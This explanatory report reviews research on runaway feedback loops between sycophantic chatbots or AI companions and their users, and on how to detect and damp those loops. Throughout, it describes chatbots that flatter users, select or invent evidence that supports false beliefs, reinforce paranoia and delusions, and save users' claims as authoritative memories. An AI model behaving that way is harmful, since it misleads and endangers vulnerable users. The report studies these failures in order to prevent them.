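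Suppose she voices the falsehood in the first round. An impartial bot would support it 40% of the time, but a sycophantic reply always does. That reply moves her odds on the falsehood from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or 60% confidence. In the next round she has a 60% chance of voicing the falsehood again, and another sycophantic reply would take her to 69%. If she voices the truth instead, the bot supports that, and she returns to 50%. To become 99% sure of the falsehood, she needs 12 more replies in favour of it than against it.

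Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 sycophancy rates, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. It became more common as sycophancy rose, clearly so even at 10%, and at 100% it happened in half of the conversations. In the other half the user became sure of the truth, but only by luck, since the replies no longer depended on the evidence. The user starts undecided, so her first opinion is equally likely to be true or false, yet judging by these results it matches her final belief about three times in four.

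With the same numbers, there is a tipping point like the one in the threshold example. If half of the bot's replies are sycophantic, the tipping point is 60% confidence in the falsehood. Below that, the replies move the user back towards the truth on average, and above it they move her further away. One misleading reply takes an undecided user to exactly 60%. If fewer than one reply in six is sycophantic, there is no tipping point, and even a firm false belief tends to weaken.

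To separate the effect of flattery from that of error, Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that sometimes made random claims, whatever the user had said. It misled the user less often than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. Random claims can obscure the evidence, but they don't reinforce a belief more strongly as the user becomes more convinced of it. The difference in how often the two bots misled the user is therefore the effect of the feedback loop.

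### True statements can mislead too

An obvious remedy is to stop the bot from inventing evidence. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a "truthful sycophant", a bot that reports only real evidence but picks the piece that best suits the user. The table shows how often each kind of reply supports the opinion the user has just voiced.

| Type of reply | She voices the falsehood | She voices the truth |
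|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 60% |
| Sycophantic but truthful | 64% | 84% |
| Sycophantic, with inventions | 100% | 100% |

With two pieces of evidence to choose from, the truthful sycophantic bot can usually find one that fits the user's belief. It misled the user less often than the bot that invents evidence, but the risk still rose with the sycophancy rate. On these numbers, a firm false belief can sustain itself once about 42% of the truthful bot's replies are sycophantic, compared with 17% for the bot that invents evidence.

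The other remedy was to warn the user that the bot might be sycophantic. She then estimated how often it was as the conversation went on. With the warning, she became falsely certain much less often. But when the inventing bot's sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%, she still became falsely certain more often than with an impartial bot. At higher rates, she noticed the constant agreement and discounted what the bot told her.

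Surprisingly, the sycophantic bot that selected true facts misled the warned user more than the one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect, since the truthful bot supports her only 64% of the time when she is wrong, while the other always does. Selected truths are also still evidence, so she can't ignore them. Even if she knew that the bot always chose its facts to please her, a reply supporting the falsehood should still multiply her odds on it by about 1.3, because such facts would be easier to find if the falsehood were true. A supportive reply from a bot that always invents what she wants to hear should not change her odds at all.

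The remaining risk is small, however. Averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible, a perfect reasoner with a correct picture of the bot can become 99% sure of a falsehood in only about 1% of conversations. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. They add that Allan Brooks came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling.

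### What the perfect reasoner lacks

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that holds only for someone who learns everything from the bot. A real person can reason badly and still be safer than the ideal user, because friends or family can challenge their beliefs.

The calculation can also include honest facts that the user comes across elsewhere, each as weak as the bot's. If half of the inventing bot's replies are sycophantic, more than two such facts per reply would make even a firm false belief weaken on average. If all its replies are sycophantic, it would take more than five. Someone who spends 14 hours a day with a chatbot may not come across that many.

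The simulated user also never forgets, so her carry-over is 1. She treats every reply as new evidence, whereas a real chatbot often repeats the same point in new words. The bot has no memory and a fixed sycophancy rate, so it responds to her latest message but doesn't adapt to her over time. The model shows that flattery can be enough to mislead a careful thinker, but it doesn't describe continuous personalization.

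Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add something like forgetting. Their variable H is the log-odds of the delusional view, so H = 0 means undecided. For a user with no leaning either way, and leaving out new evidence, it changes over time as

dH/dt = a·H − 2r·sinh(H).

Here a is the bot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's susceptibility to flattery, and r sets how strongly the user drifts back to being undecided. The function sinh(H) is close to H when H is small and grows much faster than H when H is large. Every disturbance fades if a is below 2r, but if a is above 2r, being undecided becomes unstable and the user settles on one side or the other.

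Here too, mutual influence strengthens the belief and forgetting weakens it, but the belief's strength has a ceiling. For example, with r = 0.5 and a = 1.5, the belief levels off at about 83% confidence instead of approaching certainty. But Ghosh and colleagues chose the equation and its numbers without fitting them to any conversations, so the equation can't show which side of the threshold real users are on.

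### Two copies of one model

Language models can play a user who speaks in sentences and reacts to each reply. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of simulation to support a hypothesis called bidirectional belief amplification. Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

The hypothesis is that the chatbot's sycophancy and the user's confirmation bias reinforce each other. A worried user gets a confident reply that seems to come from an impartial outsider and grows more worried, and the chatbot then adapts to the greater worry. As the user grows more attached to the chatbot, it may also replace friends who would have objected. Dohnány and colleagues expect a stronger effect in people with psychosis, who tend to form firm beliefs on little evidence. Two of them have seen similar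 patterns in patients at British clinics, but they call many parts of the proposal speculative.

In the simulation, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user wondering why their team hadn't invited them to lunch. The researchers gave the user one of several levels of paranoia and the chatbot one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. They ran each pairing ten times, for 300 conversations in all, and a third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

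Each side's paranoia predicted the paranoia in the other's next message. After adjusting for each side's own earlier messages and for the pairing, a one-point rise in the chatbot's paranoia rating went with a 0.37-point rise in the user's, and a one-point rise in the user's rating went with a 0.45-point rise in the chatbot's. The product of these two coefficients is nearly 20 times as large as the product for sycophancy between real people and models in *PRISM-X*. Dohnány and colleagues don't report how much of each side's paranoia carried over from its own previous message. If the carry-over was the same on both sides, paranoia would escalate without limit only if the carry-over exceeded about 0.59.

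But the comparison mostly shows how much the set-up matters. Some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia, so their contribution was partly built in. The researchers chose these personas to imitate what a chatbot might become after a long conversation, but the simulation doesn't show that a chatbot would change in that way. The figure of 0.37 measures how GPT-4o-mini responds when playing a paranoid person. Dohnány and colleagues accept that their simulation provides little evidence about human thinking, and present it as evidence about how the chatbot adapts.

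### Users built to make chatbots fail

Several of the same researchers later tested ordinary chatbots, without assigned personas. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a system in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays users with psychological vulnerabilities and talks to these chatbots. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or becoming dependent on the chatbot. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

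Another model scored the chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for how concerning they were. Scores were highest with users prone to psychosis or mania and lowest with obsessive-compulsive users. They rose as conversations went on. Healthy simulated users with the same six aims got less concerning replies. Newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, though Grok was an exception.

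Weilnhammer and colleagues call the pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which support that helps most people can worsen a particular person's problem. Reassurance is usually harmless, for instance, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may come to need it more and more. Some conversations stayed at low risk throughout, and in some others the risk rose and then fell.

The rise over time is hard to interpret, because the simulated users had instructions to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail. They also ended the conversation once they judged that the chatbot had failed, so many conversations ended on a high score by design. Such simulations can show that a chatbot can fail, but not how often it would fail in real conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues interpret their results as a minimum level of risk, since they tested only a limited range of users.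 That seems too strong, because the averages come from simulated users who were trying to cause failures.

In the most useful part of the study, Weilnhammer and colleagues went back to the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation and replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning, so the chatbot was responding to what the user had just said and not only to the earlier conversation.

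In the other rerun, they left the user's message alone and replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one. The chatbot's later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on average, and the difference did not measurably shrink over the next five turns. One reply can therefore have a lasting effect, which no chat log could have shown so directly.

It's unclear, though, why the effect lasted. The safer reply may have calmed the simulated user, whose calmer messages then led to safer replies in a loop. Or the chatbot may have stayed consistent with its own earlier words, as the 19 logs suggest chatbots often do. Scoring the user's messages as well would help distinguish these explanations. The judge also read the earlier conversation before scoring each reply, so the safer wording could have influenced its later scores.

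The choice of simulated user and judge also affected the scores. When GPT-5 filled both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.0 to 1.9, still lower than any other chatbot's score with the original pair. Twenty-seven clinicians judged 80% of the exchanges they read to be at least broadly plausible, but a plausible message isn't necessarily what a real patient would have written next.

### The model is not the product

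Nearly all of these tests reach the chatbot through its API, the interface that lets other software send messages to a model. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions and filters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) checked whether this difference matters. They used another language model, Kimi K2, to play users drawn to conspiracy theories, grand delusions or pseudoscience. For the website tests, research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns, divided equally between two models, each tested on the website and through the API.

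GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattering users or reinforcing their delusions, through the API as on the website. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, so researchers can't simply adjust for the interface. On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user nearly once per turn.

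On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of the conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as it went on. Later suggestions may be more useful to a user whose beliefs are growing stronger, and an average over the whole conversation would not show this difference in timing.

Results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 API tests with tests that another project had run in August using the same opening messages. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results hardly changed, so a difference in testing method is unlikely to explain the reversal.

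In one conversation, after GPT-5 repeatedly urged a simulated user to seek help, the user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, all while continuing to chat. GPT-5 responded as if this were normal. A real crisis would probably have interrupted the conversation, but a simulated user has no life outside the chat, so these simulations lack the interruptions that can damp escalation.

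### In which direction do simulated users err?

Simulated users are usually easier to deal with than people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which tested assistants on practical tasks, 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained politeness markers such as "please" or "thank you", compared with 19.9% of real users' messages. Simulated users also asked questions about twice as often. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) concludes that they create an "easy mode" for the systems they test. *TRACER* (2026) finds them too cooperative, with too few typing errors and half-finished sentences.

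A cooperative simulated user might exaggerate escalation, as the obedient bots did on YouTube. But Kirk and colleagues found that sycophancy reinforced itself on both sides only when the user was a real person, so simulations can also miss a loop that exists. Because the error can go either way, researchers can't safely treat simulated results as a worst case or divide them by a standard correction.

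Comparisons between chatbots are probably more reliable than absolute rates, because each chatbot talks to the same artificial user. The comparisons could still mislead if one chatbot handled that user's polished style unusually well.

### The simulation that is still missing

None of these simulations carries anything from one session to the next. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which have no memory, and say they therefore could not test whether memory contributes to delusions.

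Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested one step of this process in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. They ran 1,600 tasks on 16 models, using software that lets an assistant write its own notes. In the first chat, a user made a questionable claim. The researchers then deleted the conversation but kept the notes, and asked neutral questions in a new chat. The assistant relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where it had saved the claim in its notes, and in 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim with more authority than the user had.

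A passing opinion can thus come back as an established fact, which would raise both carry-over and gain. But the assistants chose what to save, so they may have saved the claims they were already likely to accept. Newer models also did much better, with GPT-6 Sol relying on the claim in about 13% to 15% of runs overall. And the user followed a script, so nothing the assistant remembered could change the user's beliefs.

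Other simulations from 2026 cover longer periods but have the same gap. *PreCoMem* (2026) includes a test with 35 sessions of ten turns, in which the script changes the user's outlook in session 21. The simulator in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) covers weeks to months, and the timing of changes in a user's preferences is also set in advance. *BeliefShift* (2026) criticises earlier memory tests for treating users' beliefs as fixed, and tracks how they change. These tests measure whether an assistant keeps up with a changing user, not whether it causes the change.

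*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) comes closer in one respect. Its simulated users live through a week of planned activities and remember how the assistant behaved, so its earlier behaviour can affect their later reactions. But the paper's purpose is to produce training data for assistants that offer help unprompted, and it doesn't measure escalation.

The nearest attempt with companions is ANCHOR, a set of 2,008 simulated conversations with 27 personas and three kinds of memory. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ANCHOR tests whether the companion's character stays consistent, and that companions recalled the user's state barely better than chance with any of the three kinds of memory. ANCHOR therefore measures the companion's drift, but not whether the user and the companion drive each other to escalate.

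A simulation of escalation under continuous personalization would need a user whose beliefs and feelings respond to the companion and to other influences, and fade between sessions. It would also need a companion whose memory updates after every session. Researchers could then run each pair for months of simulated time with both sides adapting, only the user adapting, only the companion adapting, and neither adapting. If both sides escalated much further when both could adapt than in the other versions, that would be evidence of a feedback loop. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) proposes studying one user with one system as a first step, but no published simulation appears to have made this four-way comparison.

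Behnam and colleagues have released data that could make the simulated user more realistic. The data contain 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion, over periods of up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on anything from outside the current thread, so a simulated user who constantly returns to old topics would be unrealistic. They also found that when the software presented earlier messages to a model as "memories", the share of replies that referred back to them rose by 10 to 14 percentage points, even when the reply didn't need them. But ten people are too few to represent companion users in general, and 73% of the messages come from two people's conversations.

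## Which signs would show that a loop is running away?

No published simulation follows both sides of a companion loop for months, so detecting a runaway loop requires looking at real conversations. Because a runaway loop is defined by growth, the most useful signs are changes in a conversation over time, not its intensity on any one day.

### Six signs and what else could cause them

All six signs use the same data. A language model scores or labels every message, for example for romantic warmth or certainty about a theory, and keeps the user's results separate from the companion's.

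| Sign | How to compute it | Data needed | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing drift | Subtract the average score of the first weeks from each later week's score | Scores from the first day onwards | Ordinary growing closeness, grief, illness |
| Slower recovery | After a disturbance, count the days until half of the rise has gone | A disturbance with a known date, and daily scores around it | A second disturbance, or one that continues |
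| Rising correlation between sessions | Remove the long-term trend, then correlate each session's score with the previous one's over a moving window of several weeks | Dozens of sessions at similar intervals | More frequent sessions, or a long period of stress |
| Influence that outlasts the gap | Divide the half-life of a message's influence by the usual gap between intense messages | A label for every message | A lasting mood that shows in many messages |
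| Two-way prediction | Check whether each side's past scores improve the forecast of the other side's next score | Hundreds of messages or more | Something outside the chat that moves both sides |
| Shrinking range | Count the topics discussed and the people the user sees | Topic labels and the user's own reports | Exams, a new job, moving house |

Total drift is the easiest sign to compute but the least informative. Weekly increases in drift are more useful because they keep growing in a runaway loop and eventually shrink in one that settles. But they are also noisier, since one odd week distorts two of them.

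The correlation between one session and the next depends on how often the user chats. If 80% of a mood carries over from one day to the next, sessions two days apart have a correlation of about 0.64 and sessions twelve hours apart about 0.89. If someone starts chatting more often, the correlation would therefore rise, as it would in a runaway loop, even if nothing else had changed.

Mehta and colleagues point out that influence accumulates when some of it remains as the next intense message arrives. The total after each new message approaches twice the influence of a single message if the gap between messages is one half-life, and nearly five times if the gap is a third of a half-life. In their 19 chat logs, each chatbot message's influence on the person faded fast, but new delusional messages kept arriving, so the accumulated influence stayed correlated with its earlier level over nine of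 the person's messages. Accumulation leads to a runaway loop only if it also makes intense messages more frequent or more intense.

Economists test for two-way prediction using Granger causality. Mehta and colleagues applied the same idea when they refitted their model without the chatbot's influence on the person. Even clear two-way prediction doesn't show that a loop is unstable. In the *PRISM-X* conversations, each side's behavior predicted the other's, but disturbances faded quickly.

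Estimating all four numbers in the model and calculating the growth factor is more informative, but it takes a lot of data. Even for a single series of scores with a growth factor of 0.956, ten weeks of daily scores leave a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, which is as large as the difference between the settling and runaway versions of the earlier worked example.

A simple measure of the range of topics is 1 divided by the sum of each topic's squared share of the messages. Four equally common topics give 4, while one topic with 70% of the messages and three with 10% each give 1.9. The range can also narrow for a healthy reason, if the user now discusses everything else with friends. Outside contacts matter because friends dampen escalation. *Significant Other AI* (Park, 2026) proposes a companion that tracks how often, how intensely and how exclusively someone uses it, but the paper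 presents a design without data.

### Critical slowing down

Slower recovery and rising correlation both come from the theory of critical slowing down. Many systems take longer and longer to return to their resting state as they approach a tipping point. Ecologists and climate scientists look for this slowing in lakes, fisheries and climate records.

The simplest case is a single score x that keeps a share λ of its value at each step and also receives random disturbances:

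x(next) = λ·x + noise

As λ approaches 1, disturbances fade more slowly. Half of a disturbance is gone after one step when λ is 0.5, after 6.6 steps when it is 0.9, and after 69 when it is 0.99. The correlation between one score and the next also rises, because it equals λ. The swings widen too, because their standard deviation is 1/√(1−λ²) times that of the noise, or about 1.2, 2.3 and 7.1 times for these three values.

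In the two-variable model, the growth factor corresponds to λ. If a companion's memory slowly filled with enthusiastic notes, its carry-over would rise and so would the growth factor. Recovery would then slow before the loop became unstable, and an observer could notice the slowdown without knowing its cause.

A company could measure how long users take to recover after an event that affects many of them on the same day, such as an update to a companion's personality. But an update also changes the companion, so users may settle at a new level instead of returning to the old one.

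Some transitions give no such warning. If a company switches on a stronger memory overnight, the growth factor can jump past 1 without rising slowly toward it. A single large shock can also push a user past a tipping point. In the earlier example with two resting states, small disturbances to the calm pair fade at the same rate until such a shock hits. Rising correlation and variance are usually called *early warning signals*, and *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in complex systems they may appear only very close to the tipping point.

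The signals can also appear when no tipping point is near. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), correlation and variance can both rise in a linear system because the outside disturbances change. A run of bad weeks at work could have this effect. One-off shocks tend to raise variance more than correlation, so *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends checking that both rise together. This check might rule out a single terrible week as the cause, but not months of stress.

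Studying only the systems that collapsed makes the signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) explains that a chance run of disturbances can push a system past a tipping point, and the run itself raises correlation and variance. Searching for these signals only in the logs of people who became delusional would have the same problem.

### How the warning has fared in depression

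Psychologists have tested critical slowing down as a warning of depressive relapse, probably the closest existing test of its use on individual people. Early hopes for the method came from one man with a history of depression, who rated his moods ten times a day for almost eight months while he reduced his antidepressants, and relapsed after about four months, according to *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*. The correlation between his successive ratings rose before the relapse. But the original analysis combined all his moods into one score and judged the trend from a graph, without a significance test, according to *Detecting long-lived autodependency changes in a multivariate system*.

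Early warning signals have performed poorly in larger studies. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that followed individuals over time in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*. The signals preceded fewer than half of recurrences and remissions of depression, and also appeared in around a quarter of people whose symptoms did not change abruptly. Helmich and colleagues also cite an analysis from ecology, the theory's original field, which covered 126 ecosystems and found the signals before only 13% of transitions.

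*Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* (Smit, Helmich and colleagues, 2025) reports on 37 formerly depressed people who rated their feelings five times a day for four months while coming off antidepressants. Early warning signals preceded a recurrence in only 32.9% of participants. People who relapsed showed more signals than those who stayed well, but the difference was in variance, not correlation.

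*Detecting impending symptom transitions using early-warning signals* found the opposite in people receiving treatment for depression. Correlation rose in at least one mood for 89% of those whose symptoms changed suddenly, but also for 62.5% of those whose symptoms didn't. Variance rose in about one person in nine in both groups. The two studies differ on which signal is informative.

In *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse*, Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues used smartphones to collect data automatically from 29 people with bipolar disorder for a year, and recorded 50 depressive or manic episodes. Some measures of activity and sleep were associated with the weeks before an episode, but none predicted episodes accurately enough for clinical use.

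These failures don't rule out critical slowing down in companion loops. Helmich and colleagues suggest that emotions may recover faster than researchers can measure them. A chat log can contain hundreds of messages a day, so it might capture these recoveries, but only during the hours when the user is chatting. Helmich and colleagues also point out that a bereavement can move someone to a new state without any slowing down beforehand.

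Simpler signs have done somewhat better. *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence* (Smit and Snippe, 2023) detected a rise in restlessness above the person's own usual level in 68.3% of people whose depression returned and 26.3% of the comparison group. Health Tech World's *Sleep trackers flag depression relapse early* (2026) describes a study of 93 adults in which increasingly irregular sleep nearly doubled the risk of relapse. The timing of a user's messages could reveal some irregular sleep. These signs may show that the person is in trouble, but they don't show whether the companion is contributing.

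### The same message with a different memory

The most direct test of the companion's side of the loop is to have the companion answer the same message three times, once with the user's stored memory, once without memory and once with another user's memory. A judge then scores the intensity of each reply without knowing which memory, if any, the companion used. The companion can write these replies in the background, so the user never sees them.

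Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment. They compared matching and mismatched profiles, but they scored agreement instead of intensity, and their users were fictional.

The stranger's memory serves as a control. If it made replies as intense as the user's own memory did, the companion would be reacting to personal material in general and not to its history with this user. Both memories also have to be in the same form. On one set of science questions in *Recalling Too Well* (2026), models that read extracted memories were sycophantic 2.38 times as often as models that read the raw chat history. On a set of moral questions, they were sycophantic 1.55 times as often.

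Sending a calm message and an intense one, each with and without memory, would separate the companion's gain (how much its reply intensifies per point of intensity in the message) from its carry-over (the intensity memory adds regardless of the message). Suppose the intense message scores five points higher than the calm one, and without memory the companion's replies score 1 to the calm message and 3 to the intense one. The gain is 2/5, or 0.4. If the replies with memory score 3 and 5, memory has added two points to both but left the gain at 0.4, so the extra intensity is carry-over. If they score 1 and 5, memory has doubled the gain to 0.8.

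A company could test whether a companion is changing by sending it the same messages every week. Because the messages stay the same, they could not explain any escalation in its replies. Counterfactual bots on YouTube similarly separated the recommender's influence from the viewer's.

The memory-swap test can't measure how the replies affect the user, since the user never reads them. Measuring the user's gain requires changing replies that people receive. For example, a company could randomly send consenting users either the usual reply or a calmer one, then score their next messages. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to provoke delusions for an experiment, but making some replies calmer is easier to justify.

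### Three users over ten weeks

An invented example shows why the user's gain matters. Anna, Ben and Carla use the same companion, and the two-variable model describes each pair of user and companion in weekly steps. The companion has a carry-over of 0.6 and a gain of 0.4. In week 1, each user is 3 points above their normal intensity and the companion is 2 points above its own.

Anna enjoys having someone new to talk to, which adds a steady 2.4 points a week. Her carry-over is 0.6 and her gain is 0.1, so the companion affects her a little. Ben's wife has just died. His carry-over is 0.8, and grief adds 1.2 points in the first week and 20% more each week after that, as visitors stop coming. The companion doesn't affect him, so his gain is 0. Carla's carry-over is also 0.8, and she has no outside push, but her gain is 0.6.

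| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's intensity, week 5 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| User's intensity, week 10 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Companion's intensity, week 10 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Companion's gain in the memory-swap test | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share of a small extra disturbance left after four weeks | 22% | 41% | 124% |
| User's intensity in week 11 if the companion is completely calm in week 10 | 6.9 | 18.6 | 12.4 |

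In week 5, nobody could tell Anna, Ben and Carla apart by their drift. By week 10, Anna stands out because her weekly increases have shrunk to almost nothing. But Ben's and Carla's scores are identical every week, for both the user and the companion. Ben and Carla might also both talk about fewer topics and see fewer people.

The memory-swap test can't distinguish them either, because they have the same companion. In the long run, this companion only matches a lasting rise in its user. Carla responds to a lasting rise in the companion with one three times as large, so her loop runs away.

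Carla and Ben do differ in how they recover from a small disturbance. The effect of a bad night's sleep fades for Ben even while his grief deepens, but it keeps growing for Carla. In real data, though, this small effect would be hard to distinguish from a steep trend. Correlation between sessions has the same problem, because any steep rise makes successive weeks look alike. Removing the trend would also remove most of the evidence of Carla's loop.

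A week of calm replies gives the clearest result, since Carla's intensity falls while Ben's keeps rising. A real person might have cooled down that week anyway, so a company would have to repeat the test or compare many users. Two-way prediction could in principle find the same difference from small accidental variations in the companion's replies, but not from ten weekly scores. Ben may need more help than anyone else in the example even though he isn't in a loop, and a companion that suddenly turned cool could hurt him.

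### False alarms when the condition is rare

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when few people have the condition. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That figure can illustrate the problem, though nobody knows the rate of runaway loops themselves.

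Among a million users, 700 would have the condition. A test as accurate as Smit and Snippe's measure of restlessness would correctly flag about 480 of them and wrongly flag about 263,000 other people. Only about one alarm in 550 would be right. A much better test that caught 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 630 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so one in 17 would be right. If the company ran this better test every week and the errors were independent, about 41% of unaffected users would get at least one false alarm within a year.

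A second test on the people flagged by the first would make about 85% of the remaining alarms correct, if it were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first test's. But if both tests misclassified grief as a runaway loop, both would flag Ben. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as how the user responds to calmer replies.

False alarms also do harm. Mehta and colleagues warn that automated labels could stigmatise people or lead to inappropriate restrictions on their accounts, and that religious statements and jokes are especially easy to misclassify. They consider their method unsuitable for diagnosis, screening or automated enforcement. OpenAI has introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time, but the summaries currently cover only self-harm and harm to others.

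### The privacy cost of monitoring

To detect most of these signs, a company would have to analyse months of intimate conversation, and companies already store a lot of it. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 65 users. The chatbot had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained "psychological insights", according to a report quoted in Werdmuller's *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (2026). OpenAI has since changed how the memory works.

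Monitoring would add a record of when someone seemed lonely, infatuated or deluded. Mehta and colleagues note that their method needs only a yes-or-no label for each message, so analysts wouldn't have to read the text. But the labels are sensitive too, and the researchers warn that others could use similar methods to exploit people when they are vulnerable or to keep them in harmful conversations. The planned sale of Character.AI's chat histories also shows that such records may end up with a different company from the one that collected them.

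A company could reduce the privacy risk by computing the signs on the user's own device, keeping only a weekly summary and deleting the labels. The memory-swap test requires less surveillance than the other methods because it can use standard messages instead of the user's own. It still requires access to the user's stored memory, and the memory swapped in should be that of an invented user, so that the test doesn't expose another person's private information.

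## Which limits on adaptation would stop a runaway loop?

To stop or prevent a runaway loop, a company can change how the companion adapts. In the two-variable model, a loop settles when (1−a)(1−c) > b·d. The company has little control over the user's carry-over a and gain b, but it can lower the companion's carry-over c or gain d. It can also restrict the range the companion may reach, which stops the growth at some level without changing the condition.

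### Rules for copying a user's style

*Navigating the Synchrony–Stability Frontier in Adaptive Chatbots* (Brandt, 2025) compares rules for a companion that copies its user's writing style. Eight numbers describe each message's style, including its informality, sentiment and sentence length. In the table, u is the user's current style, m is the companion's previous style and D is the distance between them. Without any limit, the companion adopts u.

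| Rule | Companion's next style | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | u if D ≤ κ, otherwise m + κ·(u − m)/D | No step is longer than κ (0.25 in the tests) |
| Moving average | (1 − α)·m + α·u | The companion moves a fraction α of the way (0.5) |
| Dead band | u if D > ε, otherwise m | The companion ignores differences up to ε (0.1) |
| Maximum radius | x if R ≤ ρ, otherwise p + ρ·(x − p)/R | The companion stays within ρ of its anchor |

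In the last row, x is the style set by another rule, p is the anchor (the chatbot's average style in conversations where it copied nobody), and R is the distance between x and p. Brandt describes the rule in this row only in words, and the formula is the simplest version of it.

Brandt applied the rules to recorded ten-minute chats from a study of 162 people. Style matching measures how similar the companion's style is to the user's, and stability measures how similar it is to the companion's own style one turn earlier. On both measures, a score of 1 means the styles are the same. Combining the moving average with the cap raised stability from 0.542 to 0.878 and lowered matching from 1.000 to 0.829. The companion also switched between formal, neutral and informal language in 9% of turns instead of 25%.

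These scores describe the styles that the rules specified, not actual replies. When GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote replies for 25 of the conversations, the combined policy raised stability by only 0.131 and 0.163 respectively, and lowered matching by 0.083 with both models. The drop in matching also depends on the conversation. In a public collection of chats between people playing assigned characters, matching fell to 0.550.

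Under the combined policy, the companion's style changed more smoothly than under unlimited copying but drifted almost as far from its baseline. Its similarity to that baseline, the third score, was 0.106 under the combined policy and 0.079 under unlimited copying. The maximum radius should prevent this drift, but adding it changed no score by more than 0.003 on three public collections. The scores may not reflect its effect, because they compare the direction in which two styles differ from the average, not how far they differ, and pulling a style back towards the anchor mainly reduces the distance.

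The recorded users also couldn't respond to the new styles, so this was not a closed-loop test. Brandt acknowledges that a real user might have moved towards a steadier companion.

Limiting style copying doesn't have to make a companion seem colder. *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports the live experiment that produced the recordings. People in it found a chatbot with a fixed style more satisfying and more personal than one that copied their style, and even rated it more adaptive (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.74). The copying chatbot may have seemed incoherent because it received new style instructions every turn, and a smoother version might have done better. The result is also weak evidence about limits on agreement or affection, which users may miss more than matching sentence lengths.

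### Why smoothing cannot stop a loop

The two-variable model can show what happens when the user does respond. The calculation that follows is not Brandt's. It applies the moving-average rule to intensity instead of style:

m(next) = (1−α)·m + α·u

The companion's carry-over is then c = 1−α, and its gain is d = α. The stability condition becomes (1−a)·α > b·α, and α cancels, leaving

1−a > b.

So whether the loop settles depends only on the user. A smaller α makes the companion less responsive, but it also makes the companion keep its existing intensity for longer, and the two effects cancel exactly.

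Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.25. Since 1 − a = 0.2 is less than b, the loop runs away at every α above zero. A disturbance eventually doubles every 18 turns with unlimited copying, every 30 turns with α = 0.2, and every 72 turns with α = 0.05. Smoothing therefore slows a runaway loop but cannot stop it. The delay still helps, because it leaves more time for sleep or a sceptical friend to interrupt. But a smoothed companion also takes longer to return to normal after its user calms down.

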